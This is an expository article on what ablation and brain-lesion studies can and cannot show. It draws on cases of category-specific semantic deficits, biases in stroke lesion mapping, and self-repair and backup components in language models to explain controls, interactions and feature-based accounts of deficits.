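For a network, researchers can build a control distribution by repeatedly ablating randomly chosen components and measuring the gap between categories each time. If 4 of 999 random ablations produce a gap at least as large as the one under study, the estimated probability of such a gap is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5 per cent. With only one random ablation, researchers cannot tell how much the gap normally varies.

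The random components should match the chosen ones in number and layer, since removing more components usually does more harm and some layers are more fragile than others. They should also be about equally active on the test questions. Setting a neuron to zero changes nothing if its output was already zero, so a control of barely active neurons will make almost any other set look important.

Matching the overall damage is harder. One way is to choose random sets of neurons that, when disabled, make the model equally bad at predicting ordinary text. This often means disabling more random neurons than chosen ones, so a single control may not match both number and damage. A researcher can run one control matched for number, to test whether the chosen neurons matter more than others, and another matched for damage, to test whether the harm they cause is more selective.

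Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, matched their control neurons only by number and layer. They looked for neurons in Llama 3, an openly available language model, that help determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The model read unfinished sentences from a large collection of British English. For each sentence, they estimated each neuron's contribution to the prediction by raising its value in steps from zero to its actual level and adding up the effects. They kept the neurons that were most often influential for each class of word, then discarded those whose influence was spread across the classes about as expected by chance.

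This left 5,228 neurons, about 1.1 per cent of those they examined. The researchers disabled them all and counted how often the predicted word changed its grammatical category, using 200 test sentences for each class. They then disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed category, by the class of the original word.

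| Neurons disabled | Nouns | Verbs | Adverbs | Adjectives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 22.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 59.2 | 41.2 |
| Random | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

The control shows that removing a random 1.1 per cent of neurons, spread across the layers in the same way, would not have the same effect. Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not report how many random sets they tried, but the difference is so large that this conclusion holds anyway.

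This result does not show that the chosen neurons are specialised for grammar. The researchers selected them partly for their strong influence on the next word, while most random neurons probably had little influence on it. Removing influential neurons is likely to change the predicted word, and a different word often belongs to a different category. A model so badly damaged that it produced only commas would score 100 per cent on this measure. The study did not test any other ability, such as recalling facts, so it could not show a dissociation between tasks.

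The researchers also did not compare how disabling the neurons for one class of word affected each of the four classes. Nouns changed least, but this could be because a damaged model tends to default to nouns.

The researchers already had neurons for a better control in the 1,395 that their last selection step discarded, which were often influential but showed no clear preference for any class of word. They could disable these and an equal number of the chosen neurons, matched by layer and average influence, and compare the results. If both sets changed the grammatical category equally often, the neurons' general influence would explain the original effect better than a role in grammar would. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had a control of this kind in their study of natural and unnatural grammars, because they chose both sets of neurons by the same measure of importance.

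## Tying the loss to the damaged part

Even a loss far outside the control distribution does not show that the damaged part normally performed the impaired function. The damage may have reached a neighbouring part that matters more, or the damaged part may only have supplied something that the part performing the function needs. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a part normally does nothing because other parts took over its function when it was removed.

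### Strokes that follow the arteries

To find out which brain area an ability needs, researchers often combine scans from many patients. They divide the brain into small cubes called voxels and check, for each voxel, whether patients with damage there have the deficit more often than other patients. This method treats damage to each voxel as independent of damage to the rest, but many of these patients have had strokes, which kill the tissue that a blocked artery supplied, so regions that share an artery tend to be damaged together.

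Suppose an ability depends on area A but not on the neighbouring area B, and damage to any part of A abolishes it. Of 40 patients, ten have lost the front of A and all of B, ten have lost the back of A and all of B, and twenty have damage elsewhere. All twenty patients with damage to B have the deficit and nobody else does, but only ten of them have damage to the front of A, and the other ten to the back. A voxel-by-voxel map would therefore link the deficit most strongly to B.

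Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is likely to be. They used real scans of 581 people with recent strokes but invented the deficits, because nobody knows the location of any real ability well enough to check a map against it. For each of 90,469 voxels, they pretended that an ability depended on that voxel alone, and labelled patients as impaired if their stroke had damaged that voxel. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the region the analysis identified.

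The errors averaged 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. They followed the blood vessels, and many pointed towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches. The average was similar, at 15.9 millimetres, when the invented ability depended on a whole cortical area and damage to at least a fifth of it caused a deficit 90 per cent of the time. Adding patients does not correct the errors, because their arteries run the same way. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (2018) points out that repeating such a study only entrenches the mistake.

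This may explain a dispute about neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to notice things on one side of space. Some evidence pointed to an area in the frontal lobe and another in the parietal lobe, but one group study placed the critical region in the temporal lobe. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that followed damage to either the frontal or the parietal area, and the standard analysis put its centre in the temporal lobe. The group study could still be right, but its map is roughly what we would expect even if the temporal region had no role in neglect.

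As a remedy, Mah and colleagues prefer to train a classifier on all the voxels together, so that it can account for which ones tend to be damaged together. The classifier correctly identified both areas in the simulation of neglect. In a similar simulation of picture naming, it reduced the error but did not eliminate it. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) also used simulated deficits with known locations, and again found that methods that analyse the whole pattern of damage made smaller errors than those that analyse one location at a time.

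Herpes encephalitis tends to damage the same brain regions from patient to patient, so studying many more people with J.B.R.'s illness would not necessarily show which of those regions had stored knowledge of animals.

Ablation mostly avoids this bias because the researcher chooses exactly what to disable and can disable neighbouring parts separately. The bias returns only if every ablation in a study removes the same parts together. For example, someone who ablates only whole layers cannot tell which attention head in a layer mattered.

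### Neurons with more than one job

Knowing exactly which component was ablated is less useful if that component does several unrelated things. Until recently, many interpretability researchers thought that most neurons were like this. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. A researcher who ablated the cat-and-car neuron and tested the model only on animals and tools would probably conclude that the neuron was specific to animals.

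Cammarata (October 2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this picture was largely wrong. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata grants that these percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single job. Many responses that look unrelated turn out to have developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

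A neuron's activation may be positive for one concept and negative for another, and setting it to zero removes both. Counting these poles separately therefore makes neurons look simpler than they are for ablation, because a neuron could have two functions even if each pole had only one. Researchers can check for this by ablating only the positive values, then only the negative ones, and comparing the losses.

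*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model raises the score of the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating it might therefore impair the model's answers to one question about computer security and another about the Bible. The neuron would seem to have two separate functions to anyone who had not noticed that both answers were "John".

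However, the 1 per cent figure concerns two concepts *at once*. A neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, and an ablation study with many questions would pick up both losses. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they compared each neuron's functions across many texts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one group of related functions, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were mixed. The risk is therefore smaller than researchers once feared, but a claim about a particular neuron still requires checking that neuron.

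The more common difficulty may now be that many neurons share each job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in their model to zero on each pass, which raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Replying to this work in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If a larger model uses more neurons for each word, removing any one of them will probably have less visible effect.

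All this evidence concerns neurons. Attention heads and whole layers are larger and may well be more mixed, as Li and Subramani's comparison of circuits suggests.

### Intact parts that stop working normally

Damage to one brain region can cause a loss of function in undamaged regions connected to it, which Constantin von Monakow named diaschisis in 1914. Diaschisis helps explain why damage in different places can cause similar deficits. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) gives the example of amnesia, which can occur without damage to the hippocampus, the structure most closely linked to memory. Researchers now sometimes map the connections of damaged sites to see whether different lesions disturb the same network.

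Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised cognitive neuropsychologists for generally ignoring this possibility. They assumed that the undamaged parts of the mind go on working as before, which she called the locality assumption. This differs from Caramazza's assumption that damage only subtracts. Damage might add nothing new and still change how the remaining parts behave, because each part responds to what it receives from the others.

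One of Farah's three examples was attention. Patients with damage to one parietal lobe respond fairly well to a target on the opposite side of space, but very slowly if a signal has just drawn their attention to the good side. Farah preferred an explanation in which the two sides compete and no part of the parietal lobe has the job of disengaging attention, although the obvious inference is that such a part exists.

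In an invented example of how this could work, a signal on the good side leaves an activity of 4 there. A target on the other side normally produces an activity of 6, but only 3 after the damage. Without a signal, the target has no competition, and the patient notices it at either strength. With a signal, 6 is still greater than 4, but 3 is not, so the patient notices the target only after the activity on the good side fades. The patient seems unable to disengage, although the damage only weakened the response to one side.

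Farah applied the same reasoning to patients who lose knowledge of living things and to patients who cannot knowingly recognise faces. She argued that in all three cases, dropping the locality assumption leads to a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

Burton and Bruce, two of Farah's critics, agreed in *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) that the locality assumption is doubtful, and said that many of their colleagues had already stopped relying on it. They denied only that giving it up requires using networks in which each concept is spread over many units. Farah complained in *More interactions on the interactive brain* (1997) that readers had taken her to say that the mind is never modular, when she had meant that it is not always modular.

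Plaut (1994) raised a different objection in the title of his reply, *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*. Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of a part working "as before". After an ablation, every remaining unit in a network has the same weights, so in one sense the damage is completely local. But many of those units receive different inputs and produce different outputs. Inferring functions from failures depends on the outputs, and by that standard the locality assumption is false for almost any network with more than one layer.

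In networks, at least, researchers can test directly whether the ablated component stored the lost information. Suppose component A detects that a sentence mentions an animal, and a later component B uses A's signal to retrieve facts about that animal. Ablating A would stop the model from retrieving those facts, and a researcher might conclude that A stores them. To check, the researcher can ablate A and set B's activity to the value it had in the intact model. If the right answers return, the facts were missing because B had lost its input.

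A more general version separates direct effects from total effects. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher ablates it and holds everything later at its normal activity. Its total effect is the change when later parts can change in response. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 2 points directly and by 5 points in total. The other 3 points come from later parts that relied on the head. If the total loss were only half a point, later parts would have made up for 1.5 of the 2 points. Both kinds of response can occur together and offset each other, so a total effect equal to the direct effect does not prove that the later parts stayed the same.

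### A chip with a Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console and removed one transistor at a time. After each removal they checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

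Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe one of these as a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors belong to circuits that carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits and a carried digit. Presumably the damaged circuit got wrong an operation that only one of the games needed in order to start.

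With only three games, this kind of selectivity is easy to find. Suppose a transistor has nothing to do with any particular game but has a one in three chance of stopping any given program, independently of the others. The chance that it stops exactly one of three games is

3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.44.

With 30 programs, it would stop about ten of them, and the chance that it stopped exactly one would be less than one in 10,000. A language model has far more than three abilities, so a component that affects one of three tested tasks may likewise not be specific to that task. Researchers can check this with little extra work by adding tasks that should be unaffected if the component is specific.

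All three games depend on the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped them, but many of those transistors probably carry signals that every operation needs, such as the clock signal that keeps the chip in step. Donkey Kong fails without the clock, but so do the other two games, so the failure doesn't show that the clock does anything specific to Donkey Kong. The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect aren't necessarily useless, since starting a game uses only part of what a processor can do.

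Lesions can tell us something about such a chip. Jonas and Kording's test was far removed from what a transistor does. If they had tested whether the damaged chip could still add pairs of numbers, some of the same lesions would have caused addition errors and pointed to the right circuit. But choosing this test would have required already knowing that processors contain adders. Interpretability researchers are in a better position when they can read what a component adds to the output, as Shone and Dunlap did with "John", and then choose test items to match.

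### Recovery and self-repair

A brain keeps changing after an injury. Saur and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamics of language reorganization after stroke*, scanned 14 patients with aphasia about two days, two weeks and ten months after a left-hemisphere stroke. At first, the surviving language areas in the left hemisphere responded weakly. By the second scan, activity had risen in both hemispheres, most strongly in right-hemisphere regions that correspond to language areas on the left, and the patients' language had improved. By the third, activity had largely shifted back to the left. What researchers conclude from a deficit may therefore depend on when they test the patient. If they test early, they may attribute a deficit to the dead tissue when it comes from connected regions that have temporarily stopped responding. They may also miss a function the tissue once had if they test after the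 patient has recovered it.

More activity in the right hemisphere does not prove that it was responsible for a recovered ability. Losing the ability again after damage to that hemisphere would be stronger evidence. In 1877 the physician Thomas Barlow described a boy who lost his speech after damage to the left hemisphere, regained it, and lost it again after similar damage to the right. The case suggests that the right hemisphere had taken over, but does not prove it, because the second lesion may have affected control of the mouth and tongue more than language.

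A network with fixed weights can't recover in this way, but other components can still compensate when one is disabled, so an ablation may not show that component's whole contribution. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled all three together, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally contributed little, had begun to copy the name instead. The researchers called these backup name movers.

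Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had backup components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network at each training step and so favors networks with spare parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. When they disabled a whole attention layer while the model completed factual sentences, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the right answer.

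McGrath and colleagues also found compensation that involves no spare part. Some late layers normally reduce the score of the word the model is about to predict, perhaps to keep it from being overconfident. When an ablation lowers that score, these layers reduce it less, which offsets part of the drop. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced this to attention heads that lower the score of a word if earlier parts of the model already predict it and it has appeared in the text. They estimated that this explained 39 per cent of the self-repair in the task with two names.

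Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model favoured the right word more without the head than with it. One cause was the last step before the output, which rescales the model's activity to a standard size. They estimated that this step could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

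Suppose a head contributes 2 points of a 10-point lead, and removing it shrinks the overall size of the activity by 5 per cent. The rescaling enlarges what remains, so the lead becomes 8 / 0.95 = 8.4 instead of 8. The lead therefore falls by 1.6 points instead of 2, about a fifth less, although no other component has changed what it does.

So "self-repair" covers quite different things. The backup name movers take over the job in a fairly literal sense, while rescaling and weaker suppression only make the loss look smaller. All of them lead to the same error in estimating what a component contributes, because the total effect understates the direct one. Studies should report the two effects together where possible.

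### Two heads that matter at different times

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, followed a change of this kind during training. They studied how models in the Pythia family use context to interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured how differently the model represented the noun, then calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings of the two meanings these differences explained. By the end of training, the differences explained 15 per cent of the variation for the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, and 52 per cent for a model with 410 million.

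In the small model, two heads in the third layer began to attend strongly to the word before the noun at about the time performance rose. Rivière and Trott disabled each head at successive points in training by setting to zero the weights that determine where it attends. Ablating the first head did more harm early on and ablating the second did more harm later, a change they call "passing the baton". Ablating both reduced performance more consistently throughout.

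A researcher who ablated only the first head, and only in the finished model, might easily have missed that head's earlier importance. The change is closer to a patient's recovery than to the Hydra effect, because the weights were changing. It does not show that the second head would have compensated if someone had ablated the first.

Disabling these two heads reduced performance clearly more than disabling two others in the same layer, by about a fifth of the intact model's score on average. But it would be wrong to call both of them disambiguation heads. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", the first head still attended to "friendly", but the second attended mainly to "of". The second head seems to attend to the previous word, which in the original sentences was always the word that settled the meaning.

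The location of the most attentive head also varied. In nine more copies of the small model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, it was in the third layer in about half and the fourth in the rest. A conclusion about a particular head may therefore hold for only one copy of a model, even when all the copies learn the task at about the same time.

In the larger model, ablating the six most promising heads had an average effect about thirty times smaller, and in the final layers the effect was generally no greater than that of ablating control heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that the functions of different heads overlap, which is plausible in a model with sixteen times as many heads. But the result would be the same if the final layers had never depended on these heads.

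### Why a null result does not prove a part idle

Suppose two models answer a question about an animal, and each has three heads, P, Q and R. In the first model, P adds 4 points to the right answer, and Q adds 4 points only if P is missing. In the second, P and Q each add 2 points regardless of the other. R does nothing in either model, and the rest of each model favours the wrong answer by 1 point. The table gives the right answer's lead.

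| Heads ablated | Lead, first model | Lead, second model | Answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | right |
| P | 3 | 1 | right |
| Q | 3 | 1 | right |
| R | 3 | 3 | right |
| P and Q | −1 | −1 | wrong |
| P and R | 3 | 1 | right |
| Q and R | 3 | 1 | right |

If a researcher ablates one head at a time in the first model, all three look equally useless. Only the joint ablation of P and Q shows that the model needs at least one of them. The usual measure of this is the interaction,

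interaction = loss from ablating both − loss from ablating P − loss from ablating Q.

In the first model the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 points, which indicates that each head can compensate for the loss of the other. In the second it is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, because the heads' contributions simply add together. Accuracy is the same in both models, since each gives the right answer until both P and Q are removed. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would therefore find what looks like a backup in the second model, where there is none. Recording the lead also avoids this mistake.

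The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Wang and colleagues had to disable three heads before the backups became obvious. One way to narrow the search is to ablate a single component and look for later ones whose direct contribution rises. In the first model, Q's direct contribution would rise as soon as P was removed, even though the answer stayed the same.

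Another way is to ablate many random sets and estimate each component's share of the loss from all of them. Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, one of the better methods in the 2024 comparison of lesion analyses, works this way. It averages what a part contributes over every order in which the missing parts could be restored. In the first model, whichever of P and Q is restored first recovers 4 points and the other recovers none, so P and Q average 2 points each and R averages 0. The second model gives the same averages. The averages therefore show which heads matter, but one still needs the interaction to tell whether they work as backups.

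Joint ablation needs its own controls because it does more general harm than removing one head. A researcher who suspects that P and Q compensate for each other should also ablate P with each of several other heads that are about as active as Q, and Q with several that are about as active as P. If nearly every pair causes a large interaction, the model may be failing because of the heavier damage. A large interaction found only for the pair P and Q is much better evidence that they perform the same function.

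## Explaining a category deficit by lost features

A researcher who has shown that a loss is real and comes from the damaged part still has to work out what that part carried, which may be something other than the category that suffered. J.B.R.'s losses, for example, extended beyond living things. In one test he identified 87 per cent of pictured objects but only 20 per cent of pictured foods, a set that included bread, ice cream and baked beans.

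### The categories that did not fit

Warrington and Shallice also asked J.B.R. and a healthy person of the same age and occupation to define 312 words, 12 from each of 26 categories. They took the categories from a published list so that their impressions of J.B.R. would not influence their choice. They used J.B.R.'s results on another word list to estimate how many words he would have known in each category if only word frequency mattered. The table gives some of the scores out of 12.

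| Category | J.B.R. | Expected from word frequency | Healthy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Body parts | 10 | 10.3 | 11 |
| Tools | 8 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Animals | 6 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Metals | 4 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Musical instruments | 2 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Fabrics | 2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Diseases | 1 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Precious stones | 1 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Fruit | 0 | 7.7 | 9 |

J.B.R. scored significantly below the expected number in 12 categories. Six were insects, fish, flowers, fruit, trees and vegetables, which fit the idea that he had lost knowledge of living things. The other six were metals, drinks, fabrics, musical instruments, diseases and precious stones. He had no trouble with body parts, and animals were not among the 12 either, perhaps because the test used common ones.

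Some of these exceptions are weak. The healthy person could define only six metals, so J.B.R.'s four may not indicate a deficit. Musical instruments are a much stronger exception, because the healthy person defined all 12.

J.B.R.'s scores fell into two clear groups. He averaged 80 per cent in his ten best categories and 7.5 per cent in his ten worst. He had evidently lost some kinds of knowledge and kept others, but his loss only roughly matched the division between living and nonliving things.

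### Strawberries, chalk and precious stones

Warrington and Shallice suggested that the underlying division was in how people tell similar things apart. A strawberry differs from a raspberry in colour, shape, size and texture, and a leopard has spots where a tiger has stripes. Chalk, crayons and pencils all make marks, but people use them on different surfaces. Jars, jugs and vases each vary greatly in appearance, and people tell them apart mainly by what they hold.

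This reasoning led to the sensory/functional theory, in which understanding living things and foods depends mainly on sensory knowledge, and understanding man-made objects depends mainly on functional knowledge. On this theory, J.B.R. had lost sensory knowledge, while V.E.R. had trouble with functional knowledge.

The theory accounts for several of the exceptions. Precious stones all have much the same use, so people have to tell them apart by appearance, and the same is largely true of fabrics. The theory might also explain why Y.O.T., who had trouble with most objects, still seemed to know about bridges and windmills, which people mostly just look at.

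Warrington and Shallice admitted that their distinction hardly applied to weather or parts of the landscape, both of which J.B.R. still knew, and they left musical instruments and body parts as anomalies. We could explain J.B.R.'s poor score on instruments by saying that people recognise them by their shape and sound. But if he had defined all 12 instruments, we could have said that instruments are tools with a particular use. The theory can explain almost any result this way unless someone first measures how much each category depends on each kind of feature.

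### A count of features and a small network

Farah and McClelland (1991) made such a measurement in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the living and nonliving things from Warrington and Shallice's main test. Half the students underlined words about a thing's appearance, and the other half underlined words about what it does or is for. The definitions of living things averaged 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. For nonliving things, the averages were 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

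The dictionary count supports only half of the theory. Definitions of living things mentioned appearance more often than function, but so did definitions of nonliving things. Dictionaries may also leave out facts that every reader knows, such as that dogs eat and see, so the count probably understates how much people know about what animals do.

Farah and McClelland then built a network to test whether these proportions were enough to produce category deficits. It had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for semantic memory, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. Connections ran in both directions within and between these groups, but the name and picture units were connected only through the semantic units. When the network received a name or a picture, activity passed back and forth for ten cycles.

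The network learned ten living and ten nonliving things, each represented by a random pattern of units set to +1 or −1. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and nonliving things used 9.4 and 6.7. No group of units stood for a category. Because the patterns were random, two living things had little in common beyond their heavy use of visual units.

The researchers trained the network to produce the rest of the pattern from each name and each picture. After each attempt, they adjusted the weights to bring every unit closer to its correct value. They went through the whole set 100 times and reduced all weights by 2 per cent after each round. These reductions spread the knowledge over many connections and make the network more resistant to damage.

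They then destroyed a random share of either the visual or the functional units and tested the network on matching names and pictures. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would score 5 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Share of units destroyed (%) | Visual damage, living | Visual damage, nonliving | Functional damage, living | Functional damage, nonliving |
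|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60 | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80 | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99 | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

The two kinds of damage produced opposite deficits, although no part of the network stored a category. The deficit for living things was much larger. Visual damage reduced performance on them to the level of guessing, while performance on nonliving things never fell below 73 per cent after functional damage. The patients differed in a similar way. V.E.R. chose the right picture for 86 per cent of animal names and 63 per cent of object names, a much smaller gap than J.B.R.'s, though the two patients took different tests.

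Farah and McClelland repeated the experiment with half as much training, with twice as much, without the gradual reduction of the weights, and with 40 semantic units of each kind. All four versions showed the same two deficits. The version with equal numbers of units is the most useful check, because the original ratio of 60 to 20 was based on counts from different groups of students.

### Opposite deficits by arithmetic

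An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose an animal has 12 visual features and 3 functional ones, while a tool has 6 of each. A patient recognises a thing if at least 60 per cent of its features survive. One patient has lost 60 per cent of all visual features, and another 90 per cent of all functional features. The table gives the average number of features that survive.

| Damage | Animal | Tool |
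|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| 60% of visual features lost | 7.8 of 15 (52%) | 8.4 of 12 (70%) |
| 90% of functional features lost | 12.3 of 15 (82%) | 6.6 of 12 (55%) |

The first patient recognises only the tool, and the second only the animal. From these results alone, someone might easily conclude that the brain has separate stores for animals and tools.

In this example, the deficit also depends on the severity of the damage. The animal becomes unrecognisable when more than 50 per cent of visual features are lost, and the tool when more than 80 per cent are. A visual lesion produces a category deficit only between these levels, because a patient recognises both things when the damage is milder and neither when it is more severe. A deficit for tools alone requires the loss of more than 80 per cent of functional features. Losing all of them would still leave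 the animal with 80 per cent of its features, so functional damage can never make it unrecognisable.

In this example, it takes less damage to produce a deficit for animals than for tools. This might be one reason deficits for living things are reported more often, though it also matters which parts of the brain an illness tends to damage.

### Losing facts that the damage did not touch

When asked about parrots, J.B.R. said "don't know". If he had lost only his knowledge of what things look like, he should still have known that parrots can talk and that people keep them as pets. Silveri and Gainotti described a similar patient in 1988, who identified only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions that left out appearance, such as "king of the jungle" for the lion. This looks like a loss of all knowledge about living things, as if the brain did store that knowledge separately.

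Farah and McClelland tested whether their network would show the same loss. They again destroyed only visual units, then measured how close the undamaged functional units came to their correct activity. They multiplied each functional unit's activity by its correct value and summed the products, scaled so that the intact network scored 1. With 80 per cent of the visual units gone, the score was 0.70 for living things and 0.84 for nonliving ones. With 99 per cent gone, the scores were 0.65 and 0.81.

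The functional units did worse because each unit relies on input from the others that represent the same thing. A living thing with 16 visual units and 2 functional ones loses almost all of this support when the visual units are lost, while a nonliving thing with 9 visual units and 7 functional ones keeps more of it. Farah later used this case to argue against the locality assumption.

The network's functional knowledge of living things was still better than its visual knowledge, as in several patients. But one of the two head-injured patients Farah and her colleagues studied performed at chance on both visual and functional questions about living things, which is harder for the theory to explain.

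Farah and McClelland also simulated a patient of McCarthy and Warrington's who had trouble with living things only when he heard their names. He identified 94 per cent of living things from pictures but only 33 per cent from spoken words, compared with 98 per cent and 89 per cent of nonliving things. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have separate stores for each combination of category and input, such as living things presented as words. Farah and McClelland's network reproduced the pattern without such stores. After they cut all the connections from its name units to its visual units, it still matched every picture to its name. When given names, it found the right picture for 80 per cent of nonliving things but for no living things.

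Cutting only 80 per cent of these connections impaired performance on nonliving things more than cutting all of them, reducing it to 66 per cent. A partial ablation can therefore do more harm than a complete one. The few remaining connections sent misleading activity to the visual units and interfered with the support those units received from the functional ones.

The same simulation weakens one of Warrington and Shallice's arguments. They took J.B.R.'s tendency to fail on the same items each time as evidence that he had lost stored knowledge. But the network also failed on the same items each time when its connections were damaged and its semantic units were all intact, because some items depended more than others on the lost connections.

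### Features that occur together

Farah and McClelland's random patterns left out the correlations between the features of real things. An animal with wings probably also has a beak, but a handle is a much weaker clue to an object's other features. McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, found that features are correlated differently in living things and artefacts, and that these correlations play an important role in how people work out what words mean. Correlated-feature accounts explain category deficits by this difference.

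Alzheimer's disease gave researchers a reason to look for such an explanation. *Modeling Double Dissociation using Widespread, Progressive Damage* points out that Farah and McClelland damaged one part of their network at a time, as a local brain injury would. Alzheimer's disease causes patchy damage over much of the brain, and there is no obvious reason for it to destroy visual features and spare functional ones. Yet in *Double dissociation of semantic categories in Alzheimer's disease*, Gonnerman, Andersen and colleagues (1997) found that some patients did worse with living things and others with artefacts, even though groups of patients with mild to moderate disease might show no difference between the categories.

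Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998), in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, built a network that could produce category deficits after either focal or widespread damage. It stored different kinds of feature in different places, as the sensory/functional theory proposes, but it did not separate categories. The deficits depended mainly on the distribution of correlated features between living things and artefacts.

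Aronoff, Gonnerman and colleagues (2003), in *Implications of Distributed Representations for Semantic Processing*, explain the predicted order of loss. Artefacts have relatively many distinguishing features, which separate a thing from others in its category, and relatively few correlated ones. Even slight damage is likely to affect a distinguishing feature and leave a patient unable to name some artefact, so patients lose artefacts steadily from the start. Living things have many correlated features, which can reactivate one another when a few are damaged. As damage grows, this reactivation fails and patients lose whole groups of animals at once.

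A simplified calculation shows how the deficit can change direction. Suppose damage destroys each feature with probability *q*. Naming a tool depends on a single feature with no support, so the patient can still name it with probability 1 − *q*. Naming an animal depends on five correlated features, which restore one another as long as at least three survive. The probability of this is

10(1 − *q*)³*q*² + 5(1 − *q*)⁴*q* + (1 − *q*)⁵.

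| Features destroyed (%) | Tools named (%) | Animals named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 99 |
| 30 | 70 | 84 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 16 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 |

A patient with 30 per cent damage seems to have a deficit for tools, and one with 70 per cent damage seems to have a deficit for animals, although both have the same disease in the same system at different stages.

### Why a saw might outlast a tiger

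Lorraine Tyler, Helen Moss and their colleagues start from almost the same ideas but predict the opposite order. In their conceptual structure account, how well a patient can identify a thing depends on whether its *distinguishing* features are correlated with its other features. A saw's serrated edge is correlated with its use for sawing, so the two can support each other after damage, whereas a tiger's stripes are not correlated with any particular thing that tigers do. The features that support one another in animals are mostly shared by all animals, such as legs and walking or eyes and seeing. These help a patient recognise that a tiger is an animal, but not which animal it is.

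In terms of the last table, this account gives the supported features to the tool and the unsupported one to the animal. The same calculation would then swap the two columns, so knowledge of animals would be impaired first and knowledge of tools later.

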